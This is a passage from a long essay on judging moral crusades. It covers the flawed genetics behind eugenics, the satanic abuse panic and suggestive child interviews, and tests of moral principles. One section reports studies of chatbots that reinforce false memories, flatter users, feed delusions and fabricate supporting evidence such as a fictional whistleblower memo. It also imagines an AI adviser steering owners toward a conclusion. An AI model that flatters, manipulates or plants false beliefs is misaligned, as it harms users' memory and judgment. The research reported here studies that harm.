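At 27 years per generation, reaching the last row would take more than 8,000 years. Progress slows because carriers are never sterilised, and they hold a growing share of the faulty copies, from nine-tenths at the start to 99 per cent by the time the condition affects 1 person in 10,000.

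The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published this kind of result in 1917, after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. He estimated that reducing cases from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years" (quoted in Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, 2026). (The formula gives nearly 300 generations.) Opponents of sterilisation soon used Punnett's figures. But Punnett was a committed eugenicist, and he concluded that eugenicists should find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

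Fisher replied in 1924 that, on Punnett's own assumptions, cases would fall by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. He also argued that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other, so sterilisation would remove more of the faulty genes and cases would fall faster. Fisher was right that a policy can be worth having even if it doesn't eliminate every case. So the calculation that elimination would be slow, which people still cite as the refutation of eugenics, disproves only promises like Davenport's.

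Britain's Eugenics Society then briefly used Fisher's figure as propaganda, an episode Aylward and McGuire (2025) reconstruct from its archives in *Defective data*. The Society wanted Parliament to legalise voluntary sterilisation, and it distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president, Sir Bernard Mallet, also asked Fisher for a pamphlet for doctors, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", with a formula or two, but Fisher never wrote it. In July 1930 leading members of the Society told readers of The Lancet that the 17 per cent would follow "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". This was wrong, because the figure depended on the assumption of a single gene.

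Doctors who ran institutions were unimpressed. Frank Gill reported that very few of the parents of 2,500 inmates at one Lancashire institution were certifiable. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold estimated that about 5 per cent of certified patients had certified parents, so sterilising patients could prevent at most about 5 per cent of cases. On Punnett's model, if affected people had as many children as anyone else, 19 per cent of cases would have an affected parent. Officials may have missed some affected parents, but if that didn't explain the gap, either the single-gene claim was wrong or the feeble-minded were not having the large families that had alarmed the eugenicists. The Society's general secretary then learned that Fisher had meant his figure only as an academic correction to the way people were using Punnett's work. By the end of 1930 the Society had dropped the figure from its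 pamphlet.

### Why the single-gene premise was false

No single gene for feeble-mindedness existed, because feeble-mindedness was not a single condition. The American geneticist T. H. Morgan wrote in 1925 that it was "extravagant" to claim a single Mendelian factor for it until someone could say where it began and ended, and how many physical defects might produce it. Karl Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm had already used mental tests to argue that ability shades gradually from normal to defective, according to the summary in the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. A single gene that people either have or lack does not easily explain this range.

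The best evidence came from the physician Lionel Penrose, who studied patients at an institution in Colchester. His survey, published in 1938, found many different causes, some genetic and some environmental. Some patients did have recessive conditions, such as phenylketonuria, which prevents the body from processing a common component of protein. Doctors now avert the disability by putting affected babies on a special diet. So even where the single-gene premise held, it did not follow that sterilisation was the answer. Penrose argued that a slight improvement in the environment "could easily swamp any effect" of different birth rates on the population's genes. By 1946 he estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect, which made Punnett's idea of restricting the carriers absurd.

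Aylward and colleagues trace how belief in the gene spread from one expert to the next. Goddard published pedigrees that seemed to show recessive inheritance. The Harvard geneticist Edward East repeated Goddard's finding as fact, without a reference. Punnett took his premise and his starting figure from East. Fisher adopted Punnett's model for his calculation and took his evidence about who married whom from Goddard. A reader in 1924 could have counted four authorities, but they relied largely on Goddard's data. Later scholars found that Goddard's work was full of confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication.

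The methods at Cold Spring Harbor were little better. One field worker relied on a few old neighbours to describe a man who had died almost fifty years earlier as "a peculiar, silly old fellow", and her impressions went into a pedigree chart of the family's mental traits. When two normal parents had a feeble-minded child, the researchers assumed that both were carriers and then searched the family's past for relatives they could call feeble-minded. Davenport also published pedigrees as evidence that pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, and love of the sea, which he found in the families of naval officers, were inherited. But families share diets and occupations as well as genes, so the pedigrees couldn't show that either trait was inherited.

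Some of the studies included a family only if at least one child was affected, a flaw that the statistician David Heron pointed out at the time. This can greatly inflate the share of children who are affected. When couples in which both partners are carriers have two children each, a quarter of all their children will be affected. Among the families with at least one affected child, the share is 57 per cent, because the couples whose children are both healthy have been left out.

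### The critics, and why few people listened

Heron published his attack in 1913, fourteen years before *Buck v. Bell*. He wrote that the American researchers had collected their data with a bias towards Mendelism, presented it with "extraordinary carelessness", and drawn conclusions it did not justify. In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas complained that eugenicists had turned "Nature not nurture" into a dogma when they should have begun by finding out which traits people inherit. In 1924 the zoologist H. S. Jennings declared that the doctrine of one gene for each characteristic was dead.

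Some of the useful critics came from outside biology. Laughlin had told Congress that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were over-represented in American prisons, and he took this as evidence of inherited criminality. Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration, noticed that Laughlin had compared prisoners in 1921 with the general population of 1910, and had not allowed for both prisoners and new immigrants being disproportionately young men. On the army's intelligence tests, immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, and the psychologist Carl Brigham concluded that the quality of immigrants was declining. The journalist Walter Lippmann found that scores rose more closely with years of schooling.

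G. K. Chesterton, in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), objected that Britain's law on mental deficiency was so vague that officials could use it against a sulky tramp or a shy labourer. This was a layman's version of Morgan's point about definitions. Clarence Darrow, who was also attacking Prohibition in those years, doubted in *The Eugenics Cult* (1926) that anyone knew how to breed better people or could be trusted with the power to try. The Catholic Church opposed eugenics from early on, as Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* notes. In 1930 Pope Pius XI denied that governments had any right to harm the bodies of people who had committed no crime.

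The laws went ahead partly because many scientists kept their doubts to themselves. Morgan resigned from a eugenics-minded committee of breeders in 1915 because it was claiming more than it could justify, but he explained this only in a private letter to Davenport. Allen argues that because critics mostly used letters and academic journals before 1925, the public believed that genetics as a whole supported eugenics. Britain's Genetical Society was still silent in 1934, when a member proposed that its committee should be free to comment on heredity in the press, with Nazi claims about "Jewish blood" in mind. Haldane, then the president, detested the Nazis but feared splitting the society, and the members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five.

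The critics who did speak out were easy to discount. Heron was a eugenicist who feared that bad research would discredit the cause, and he belonged to a school of statisticians that had been feuding with Mendel's followers for years. *The failure of a scientific critique* (Spencer and Paul, 2000) studies how little his attack achieved. Chesterton was a journalist and Darrow a lawyer. The Pope objected on religious grounds, which many progressives counted in favour of eugenics. Someone who looked only at credentials would have wrongly sided with Davenport over Chesterton, Darrow and the Pope.

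### The gap between refutation and repeal

The main scientific objections to eugenics were available before 1920, according to the historian Diane Paul in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*. Yet she reports that between 1933 and 1940, Germany, Japan and all the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws, and other governments enforced existing ones more strictly. She finds that these dates don't fit the usual story that eugenics collapsed as genetics improved. She suggests that the Depression helped sterilisation spread, because it cost less to sterilise people and send them home than to keep them in institutions.

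Better science changed the eugenicists' arguments more than their conclusions. They stopped promising to eliminate feeble-mindedness in a generation or two. But even Jennings, who did much to explain to the public how slow this elimination would be, wrote that "every case saved is a gain". Paul adds that many advocates of the laws did not care whether the cause was heredity or environment. They thought feeble-minded people made bad parents and institutions cost too much.

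Paul attributes the eventual collapse mainly to changed values, first through revulsion at Nazi crimes and then through the movements for civil rights, patients' rights and women's rights. She acknowledges that her evidence comes mostly from a few famous scientists and that the discoveries may have had delayed effects. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen gives advances in genetics much more credit. Science did help end the Eugenics Record Office. Outside reviewers whom the Carnegie Institution called in during the 1930s found the office's files nearly worthless, and its funding stopped at the end of 1939. Even so, the sterilisations of 1973 took place sixty years after Heron's pamphlet.

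### Buchanan's diagnosis

Allen Buchanan argued in *Social Moral Epistemology* (2002) and then in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007) that many supporters of eugenics did care about individual rights. In his view, they set those rights aside because experts had persuaded them that a hereditary catastrophe was coming, and ordinary morality allows the state to override some rights in an emergency, as when it quarantines the sick. Holmes reasoned in much this way when he compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination. Buchanan was disputing an explanation philosophers often give, that eugenics was a failure of moral principle in which people put the good of the race above the rights of individuals.

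On this account the fault lay in false beliefs, which spread because people deferred too much to scientists, so better moral principles would have offered little protection. Buchanan wants ethics to include social moral epistemology, his term for the study of how institutions spread or correct the beliefs that moral conduct depends on. Buchanan (2009) adds in *Philosophy and public policy* that individuals and institutions need protective virtues, habits that guard against false claims that exploit people's moral feelings.

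The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, in an online discussion of Buchanan's article, objected that it gives no reason to think institutional reform would have produced better beliefs. Somebody has to decide which research needs extra scrutiny, and that person may be biased too. In the United States, eminent institutions helped spread the error. The Carnegie Institution paid for it, Harvard's geneticist repeated it, and the Supreme Court upheld a law based on it.

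The British case partly supports Buchanan. Doctors with their own patients and journals challenged Fisher's number, and within months the Eugenics Society had stopped using it. But when the House of Commons rejected the sterilisation bill in July 1931, by 167 votes to 89, some opponents objected on moral grounds, doubting that people with mental disabilities could knowingly consent.

Kershnar's other, deeper objection is that coercive eugenics was wrong because it was coercive, so better genetics would not have made it right. Even if Fisher's model had been perfectly true, the state would have had to sterilise 10,000 people in a population of a million to have about 1,740 fewer cases in the next generation, assuming it was the same size. That is nearly six forced operations for each case prevented. Most people today would still call this a grave wrong, and Catholics could say so in 1930 without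 knowing any genetics. Governments can also force sterilisation on people without any theory of bad genes, as India's did in the 1970s.

Buchanan persuasively explains how decent people came to support the laws. Knowing the facts would have stopped supporters who thought rights give way only in an emergency, since there was no emergency. But the advocates Paul describes cared about cost and bad parenting, and would have supported the same laws without the genetic claims. Only a better moral principle would have stopped them, so anyone judging a moral crusade has to check both the facts and the principle.

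### What to ask about an expert's claim

Checking the facts starts with finding the premises the conclusion depends on. A judge can do this by removing each premise in turn and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Fisher's figure of 17 per cent, for example, does not follow without the assumption of a single recessive gene. If a premise fails and a campaigner still demands the same law, as many eugenicists did, the stated evidence was not the real reason, and the judge should ask for the real one.

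The judge then asks who tested each of these premises, and on what data. This means tracing the claim back to the people who made the observations, as someone could have traced it from Fisher to Punnett, East and finally Goddard. A layperson can often do some of this. Gilman and Lippmann had no training in genetics, and they found the eugenicists' errors largely by asking what comparisons they had made.

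It also matters whether the authority's expertise covers the premise. Fisher was a superb judge of whether the figure of 17.4 per cent followed from the assumptions. But he had no special knowledge of the patients in Lancashire, and Gill and Tredgold knew far more about them. Nor did his talent for statistics give him any authority on what the state may do to people. *A Criticism of the New Nomenclature* (1914) reports that doctors, statisticians and biologists each already claimed to be the proper authority on heredity and mental disorder.

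These questions can do harm if someone uses them only to find excuses. Experts are right far more often than the example of eugenics suggests, and a person who rejected every claim with a gap in the support behind it would reject much of modern medicine. When a premise fails the check, the judge should lower their confidence in the conclusion by as much as that premise supported it. The hereditary form of eugenics loses nearly all its support this way, while the 1910 case against heavy drinking lost little when the story about burnt throats turned out to be false.

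An AI adviser's expertise is awkward to judge, because it can discuss every field but has usually observed nothing itself. One trained on the textbooks of 1925 would probably have vouched for Goddard. The dog owner should ask it which studies the claim about distress depends on, and read at least one of them to see where the dogs came from. If they were patients at a clinic for dogs that panic when left alone, the researchers have repeated the mistake that Heron found in the family studies, and the results show little about a dog that sleeps until six.

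## Check how the testimony was obtained: the satanic abuse panic

The dog case relies on testimony as well as studies, because newspapers are printing owners' confessions. Even a sincere witness can be wrong.

The error in the satanic abuse panic lay in how therapists and investigators obtained children's stories. Hardly anyone disputed that adults must protect children from abuse. Campaigners could also point out that doctors had ignored the physical abuse of children until 1962, so anyone who doubted a child's story seemed to be repeating that mistake.

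### From one patient's memories to hundreds of children

In 1980 the Canadian psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith, whom he later married, published *Michelle Remembers*. In therapy with Pazder, Smith had come to remember a satanic cult torturing her when she was five. Investigators could not confirm any of the story and found no sign of the long absence from school that it required. The book became a bestseller and gave therapists and police a picture of what satanic abuse was supposed to look like.

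Pazder practised an early form of recovered memory therapy, in which therapists used hypnosis, guided imagery or the sedative sodium amytal to bring back traumas they believed their patients had buried. *The Courage to Heal*, a popular 1988 self-help book, told readers that if they thought they had been abused and their lives showed the symptoms, they had been. Patricia Burgus came to believe during treatment in Chicago that she had been a high priestess in a cult that ate human flesh. She sued, and the hospital and her doctors settled in 1997 for $10.6 million.

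The panic reached young children in 1983, when a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told police that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin preschool, had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families, naming Buckey, listing the sexual acts they were investigating and asking parents to question their children. Staff at a therapy centre then interviewed about 400 children, often with puppets, and concluded that about 360 had been abused. The children's stories came to include animal sacrifice, flying witches and tunnels under the school. Investigators dug for the tunnels in 1985 and found none.

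Prosecutors charged seven people and dropped the charges against five of them in 1986. In January 1990 a jury acquitted Buckey's mother on all counts and Buckey on most. A second jury could not agree on the rest, and the prosecutors dropped the case. It was the longest and most expensive criminal case in American history. It produced no convictions, but Buckey had spent five years in jail.

Other defendants fared worse. A New Jersey jury convicted the nursery teacher Kelly Michaels in 1988, and she served five years before an appeal court reversed the verdict. In Texas, Fran and Dan Keller received 48-year sentences after a therapist reported that a three-year-old patient had accused them. They left prison in 2013, and prosecutors accepted in 2017 that they were innocent. The panic also spread to Canada, Brazil, Europe and New Zealand. On the Scottish islands of Orkney, social workers took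 nine children from their homes in 1991 and had to return them within weeks. A New Zealand jury convicted the crèche worker Peter Ellis in 1993. The Supreme Court quashed his convictions in 2022, three years after his death.

### What the inquiries found

Kenneth Lanning, the FBI's specialist in crimes against children, tended to believe the first stories of satanic abuse he heard, in 1983. By 1992, when he published a guide for investigators, hundreds of people were alleging that cults had murdered tens of thousands of victims, but he had found little or no corroborating evidence. Murder on that scale should have left bodies, blood and missing persons, and some of the many supposed participants should have confessed or informed on the others.

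The British government asked the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine to investigate. Her 1994 report identified 84 cases of alleged ritual abuse in England and Wales between 1988 and 1991. She found material evidence of ritual in three of them, and none of the three was satanic. In those cases the abusers had claimed magical powers in order to control the children. She also concluded that many of the stories attributed to young children were shaped considerably by the adults who had questioned them.

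In the United States, the psychologists Gail Goodman, Bette Bottoms and Phillip Shaver surveyed more than 11,000 therapists, prosecutors, police departments and social service agencies. The respondents knew of more than 12,000 accusations, but none had led investigators to an organised satanic cult that abused children. The survey did find a few lone offenders and couples who used satanic trappings to frighten their victims. Among the therapists, a very small share reported most of the cases, which suggests that their own methods or expectations were producing the stories.

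### How an interview creates a false report

A child who has nothing to report can end up accusing someone in a series of small steps:

1. The interviewer believes before the interview that abuse took place, and treats a denial as a sign of fear.
2. The interviewer asks a question that contains the answer, such as whether the teacher played the naked game.
3. The child says no, and the interviewer asks again. Adults usually repeat a question when the first answer was wrong, so the child tries another.
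4. The interviewer mentions that the other children have already told.
5. The interviewer praises the child for a yes and shows disappointment at a no. One McMartin interviewer suggested that a child who couldn't remember must be dumb.
6. The interviewer invites the child to pretend or to guess what might have happened.
7. The guess goes into the notes as a disclosure, and the next interviewer asks for more detail about it.

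Kyle Zirpolo, one of the children in the McMartin preschool case, told the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that he had made up his accusations. He recalled that when the interviewers didn't like an answer, they asked again until he gave the one they wanted.

Sena Garven, James Wood and two colleagues tested these techniques in 1998. A man visited a nursery, read the children a story and handed out treats. A week later the researchers interviewed 66 children aged three to six for about five minutes each and asked about things he had not done, such as tearing a book. Children who heard only leading questions falsely answered yes 17 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those whose interviewers also used the McMartin techniques, including praise and talk of what other children had said.

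A follow-up, *Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), tested two of the techniques separately in interviews with 120 children aged five to seven. Praise for the expected answers and disappointment at the others raised false allegations against a classroom visitor from 12 to 35 per cent, and claims of fantastic events, such as a helicopter ride away from the school, from 5 to 52 per cent. The children repeated these claims in a second interview without praise. Telling a child what others had said made much less difference, so praise was probably the more dangerous technique.

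*Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) analysed 54 interviews from these two cases and from an ordinary child protection service, and found that suggestive techniques were much more common in the day-care cases. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that children give longer and more accurate answers to open questions, such as "Tell me what happened". The McMartin experiments are therefore a reason to distrust one way of questioning children, not children in general.

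### Adults who remembered what never happened

A young child may say yes only to please an interviewer, without believing it. Recovered memory therapy also raised the question whether suggestion can make an adult sincerely remember an event that never happened.

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, tested this with 24 adults. Each received a booklet describing four events from their childhood, which the researchers said had come from an older relative. Three were real. The fourth was a false story in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and was rescued by an elderly woman. The relative had confirmed that this never happened. The participants wrote down what they remembered and were then interviewed twice, one or two weeks apart.

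Seven of the 24 participants claimed in the booklet to remember the false event at least partly, and six still did in the interviews. They described their false memories in about 50 words on average, against 138 for real events, and rated them as less clear, although the clarity ratings for the false memories rose from 2.8 to 3.6 out of 10 between interviews. When the researchers revealed that one event was false, 19 of the 24 correctly identified it. But one woman in a filmed demonstration was so sure of her false memory that she phoned both her parents to check it.

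The study had so few participants that it could show only that such memories are possible, which is all Loftus and Pickrell claimed. Later experiments give a better idea of how common they are. Researchers in Ireland repeated the procedure with more people and classed 35 per cent of them as having a false memory. An analysis of eight similar studies, with a total of 423 participants, found a rate of 30 per cent. The rate was 46 per cent when the researchers used personal details and asked people to imagine the event without showing them a photograph of it.

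These percentages depend on what counts as a memory. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reexamined the Irish transcripts and found that people the original researchers had counted as having a false memory recalled, on average, fewer than two of the six suggested details. A fifth of those counted as having a full memory did not recall being lost at all. Participants also reported far fewer false memories than the researchers had attributed to them. So fewer than a third of people may form a complete false memory after a couple of interviews.

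Getting lost is also an ordinary childhood mishap, unlike torture by a cult, and no ethical experiment could try to implant a memory of such torture. But therapy patients went through months or years of suggestion, often under hypnosis, from someone they trusted. Burgus's case shows that this could produce memories far stranger than one of getting lost.

### Would the same testimony have appeared anyway?

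These experiments all measure how often a method of questioning produces reports of something that never happened. When a moral claim relies on testimony, we can similarly ask whether the method used to obtain that testimony would have produced it even if nothing had happened.

The rates in *Allegations of wrongdoing* show how much the interview method matters. Suppose an interviewer asks children 1,000 questions, each about a different misdeed by a visitor, and 100 of the misdeeds took place. The experiment did not measure how often children confirm true misdeeds, but suppose they say yes to 90 per cent of them however the interviewer behaves. Neutral interviews then produce 90 true accusations and 108 false ones, so 45 per cent of the accusations are true. If the interviewer praises the expected answer, the false accusations rise to 315, and only 22 per cent of all accusations are true.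 If a method made children say yes every time, an accusation would have a 10 per cent chance of being true, the same as before the child answered.

Collecting more testimony with the same bad method doesn't make it more reliable. Hundreds of McMartin children told similar stories, but they had similar interviews and their parents had read the same letter.

New Jersey's courts adopted a version of this check in the Michaels case. Famous Trials' *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* presents a group of social scientists' argument that faulty interviews may have distorted the reports of the 20 child witnesses. In 1994 the state's Supreme Court ruled that if a defendant can point to suggestive questioning, prosecutors must show before trial that the child's testimony is still reliable.

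Strict interviewers will miss some real abuse, because some abused children say nothing in answer to an open question but might have told the truth in answer to a direct one. If testimony fails the check because the child would have made the accusation whether or not the abuse took place, it is evidence of neither abuse nor innocence.

### Cheit's dissent

That last point is the basis of the most serious challenge to the usual history. In *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014), the political scientist Ross Cheit argues that journalists and psychologists turned very different cases into one simple story about hysteria, and so hid real abuse. After years of reading trial records, he reports that many of the supposed witch-hunts began with credible evidence that later accounts left out. He accepts that the McMartin investigation went badly wrong, but he thinks there were good reasons at the start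 to suspect Buckey. He also fears that the story has made courts and the public too ready to dismiss what children say.

The Michaels case began with a remark that no investigator had prompted. While a nurse was taking a four-year-old boy's temperature with a rectal thermometer, he said that his teacher did the same to him at nap time. Cheit is right that this remark deserves more weight than anything the children said after months of questioning. But a boy whose teacher had once taken his temperature in some other way might have said it too, so the remark was a good reason to investigate but weak evidence for a conviction.

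Wood, who had helped run the McMartin experiments, replied in 2017 with the journalist Debbie Nathan and two other co-authors, accusing Cheit of factual errors and of leaving out evidence that favoured the defendants. Much of the medical evidence from these cases has also lost its value, because paediatricians later found the same supposed signs of abuse in children who had not been abused. The emergency-room doctor whose testimony helped convict the Kellers eventually said he had mistaken normal anatomy for an injury.

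The interviews ruined the evidence that might have settled some of these disputes. About twenty years after the McMartin trial, R. Edward Geiselman, an expert on interviewing witnesses, told UCLA that people still argued about whether anything had happened there. Cheit may be right about particular defendants, and each case should be judged on the evidence that existed before the leading questions began. None of this supports the claims about satanic cults, because Lanning, La Fontaine and Goodman's team looked for evidence of them outside the interviews and did not find it.

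### Chatbots as leading questioners

A chatbot can do most of what the McMartin interviewers did. It can agree with what a user suspects, praise the user for noticing and add details. One difference is that the suspicion usually starts with the chatbot's user, whereas the McMartin interviewers suggested it to the children.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then questioned all but a control group about it before testing their memory. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although they had come on foot. One group filled in a survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to GPT-4, which the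 researchers had told to reinforce the false details. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group reported as real.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The chatbot group at first made more than three times as many errors as the control group, but less than twice as many a week later, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. GPT-4 was following instructions to mislead, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can mislead a witness but not that it does so by default.

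In the same team's next study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some groups then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. People whose chatbot slipped in false points had the most false memories, more than those who read a misleading summary. This study has the same limit as the earlier one. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the researchers tested memory immediately and used material that had no personal importance to the participants.

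More recent work looks at chatbots that nobody has told to mislead, though it measures their effect on beliefs rather than memories. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. They saw 2-4-6, told a chatbot their guess, received another example and then guessed again. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel confirmed. Of the people using GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guess. More people dropped out of the second group, which may have inflated its result somewhat, but the gap is large.

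Batista and Griffiths also prove that evidence chosen to fit people's guesses does not, on average, bring them any closer to the truth, even if they reason perfectly from what they see. Suppose the evidence so far supports theory A at 70 per cent and theory B at 30 per cent, and that 70 in 100 people mention A to a chatbot while the other 30 mention B. The chatbot gives each person examples that fit the theory they mentioned, and they become surer of it. The average belief in A is still 70 per cent, but nearly everyone is now more confident. The examples can all be true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds in a similar model that a chatbot can lead users into delusion using only true facts, by selecting the ones that agree with them.

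Chatbots differ greatly in how readily they feed a suspicion. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions while using chatbots, and recorded how newer models replied. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's false belief, in 86.2 per cent of the replies tested. The rate was 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 64.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the rate by about four percentage points. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose harmful conversations, so rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower.

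Some chatbots also supply evidence for the suspicion. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that flattery and fabricated support tend to appear in the same reply. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had an AI system play a user with suspicions about vaccines. GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, then remarked that the result read like a real leak. GPT-5 behaved much better in their tests, but it still flattered the user nearly once per reply.

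Chatbots can also be good interviewers. Sun and colleagues showed a video to 78 children aged six to eight and had either ChatGPT or untrained adults choose the questions about it. ChatGPT's questions drew out less false information overall, but only because it asked fewer of them. The rate per question was about the same. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* reports that GPT-4, with suitable instructions, asked more open questions than psychologists did. The harm comes from how a system asks and answers, which its developer can change.

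If an AI adviser tells millions of owners that their dogs are suffering and then asks whether they have noticed, it can create the testimony that appears to support its claim. Camera recordings, or answers owners gave before hearing the claim, would be far better evidence.

Users can also check whether a chatbot is only agreeing with them by opening a new conversation, turning off any memory of earlier ones, and stating the opposite suspicion just as confidently. If the chatbot supports that one too, its agreement with the first was not evidence for it. But a new conversation can't undo any changes the first one made to the user's own memory, so anyone with a suspicion about something they witnessed should write down what they remember before asking a chatbot about it.

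## Test the moral principle itself

Suppose camera recordings show that most dogs suffer badly while their owners are at work. The adviser's conclusion still depends on the moral principle that nobody should make an animal suffer badly for convenience, which the recordings can't test. An owner who has never held this principle needs a way to tell whether it is better than what they believed before or just newer.

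*Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) surveys the criteria philosophers have proposed for moral progress. Some philosophers use a single measure, such as total happiness, while others use several. Martha Nussbaum, for example, lists ten capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Many theorists state no criterion. They start from changes that most people now count as progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and try to explain how they happened. Critics object that this takes today's values for granted, which is a serious fault when judging a claim that those values are wrong.

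Sauer and colleagues favour several criteria, because someone who considers only freedom, for example, will miss other things that matter. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), also favour more than one, and add that any list must stay provisional because the biases that misled earlier generations still affect us.

### Consistency with what we already accept

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give the most developed account of how consistency could improve moral beliefs, which *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examines closely. In this account, a person compares two cases they consider alike in every morally relevant way, notices that they judge the two differently, and gives up the less tenable judgment. The dog owner may think it cruel of a neighbour to leave a dog tied up in the yard all day. If the owner's own dog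 suffers just as much indoors, the owner has to condemn both, excuse both or find a relevant difference.

Consistency doesn't determine which moral judgments to accept. Justice Holmes argued from consistency when he compared forced sterilisation to compulsory vaccination, but his readers could have accepted both, rejected both, or distinguished them because a vaccinated woman can still have children. Consistency also doesn't determine who counts. Buchanan and Powell describe a Nazi teachers' manual that told schools to instil the Golden Rule but apply it only to "racial comrades", a rule that pupils could have followed with perfect consistency.

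The order of the cases also affects how people judge them. In an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, participants judged two ways of saving five people, one in which the rescuer killed one person by direct physical contact and another in which one person died as a side effect. Participants were more likely to rate the two alike if they had read about the direct killing first. An AI adviser chooses the order of its examples, so an owner who finds a comparison convincing should consider the cases again in the opposite order.

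### When a good argument leads somewhere terrible

Suppose the adviser now argues that owners who work away from home should have their dogs put down. It gives three premises: a life of daily misery is worse for a dog than no life, nobody else will take these dogs, and owners must do whatever is least bad for the dog. The owner finds each premise 90 per cent likely and can't fault the logic.

If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the owner should be at least that confident in the conclusion. But suppose the owner is practically certain that killing millions of healthy pets would be wrong. Then the owner should be practically certain that at least one premise is false, even without knowing which. The owner's confidence in each premise should fall from 90 to about 63 per cent.

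This reasoning would have been useful in the 1930s. Buchanan and Powell describe how leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations were in an inevitable struggle to dominate or perish. If that had been true, striking first would have been rational. Someone who thought wars of conquest were monstrous had good reason to doubt that belief even before political scientists refuted it.

The same move can protect a prejudice. Many people once felt sure that interracial marriage was wrong, and could have used that certainty to dismiss any argument for allowing it. It helps to ask what provokes the revulsion. Horror at operating on an unwilling woman is a reaction to what someone would do to her. The disgust that eugenicists stirred up by comparing people to vermin and sewage was directed at the people themselves, which makes it much weaker evidence of a wrong. Even horror at an act can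 mislead, since ordinary surgery would horrify someone who had never heard of it.

An AI adviser can produce a fluent argument for almost any conclusion, so the fact that its user has no reply ready shows little.

### Who the view includes

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer judges a moral change by whether it expands the circle of beings whose interests count. The circle has grown from family and tribe to nation and, in principle, to all of humanity, and Singer argues that it should also include most animals. The principle about dogs easily passes this test.

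Buchanan and Powell also treat inclusion as a particularly important kind of progress, and they try to explain why societies lose it. In their account, human moral psychology evolved among small groups for whom trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while shunning a harmless one only lost an opportunity. People can learn to include outsiders when life is safe. When they believe that outsiders threaten them, they tend to exclude them again, and the belief needn't be true. Leaders who gain from exclusion can create it:

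1. They describe some group as different and dangerous.
2. People take bad conduct by a few members as typical of them all, which they seldom do with good conduct.
3. Teachers, doctors, officials and the media repeat the message, and the public defers to them.
4. Comparisons with vermin, disease or demons weaken people's reluctance to do harm.
5. The group responds to hostility with fear or hostility of its own, which seems to confirm the original claim.

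Eugenics follows most of this pattern. Its campaigners warned of a hereditary catastrophe, spoke of defects passing from parent to child as though they were infections, and calculated what "defectives" would cost everyone else. It fails the inclusion test because the people it targeted lost a protection against forced surgery that others kept. Buchanan and Powell ask readers to judge their theory by how much it explains, and do not claim that any single observation could refute it. The theory is safer to use as a list of warning signs than as an established law of history.

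The other crusades appear to do much better. Prohibitionists spoke for battered wives and hungry children. Campaigners against satanic abuse spoke for children whom adults had ignored. Supporters of population control, and even eugenicists, could say that they were protecting future generations, whom Singer also wants to include.

So a judge also has to look at who loses protection. The satanic abuse panic took the benefit of the doubt away from nursery teachers and cast them as servants of the devil, much as step 4 describes. Population control took decisions about childbearing away from living people for the sake of people who did not yet exist. Prohibition limited everyone's freedom to buy a drink and gave the Ku Klux Klan a pretext for pursuing immigrants. But such losses are not always unjust. Abolition took away slaveholders' power over other people, and laws against child abuse put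 guilty people in prison. The judge must ask whether the people who lose protection did what the campaigners say, which the judge can't determine from inclusion.

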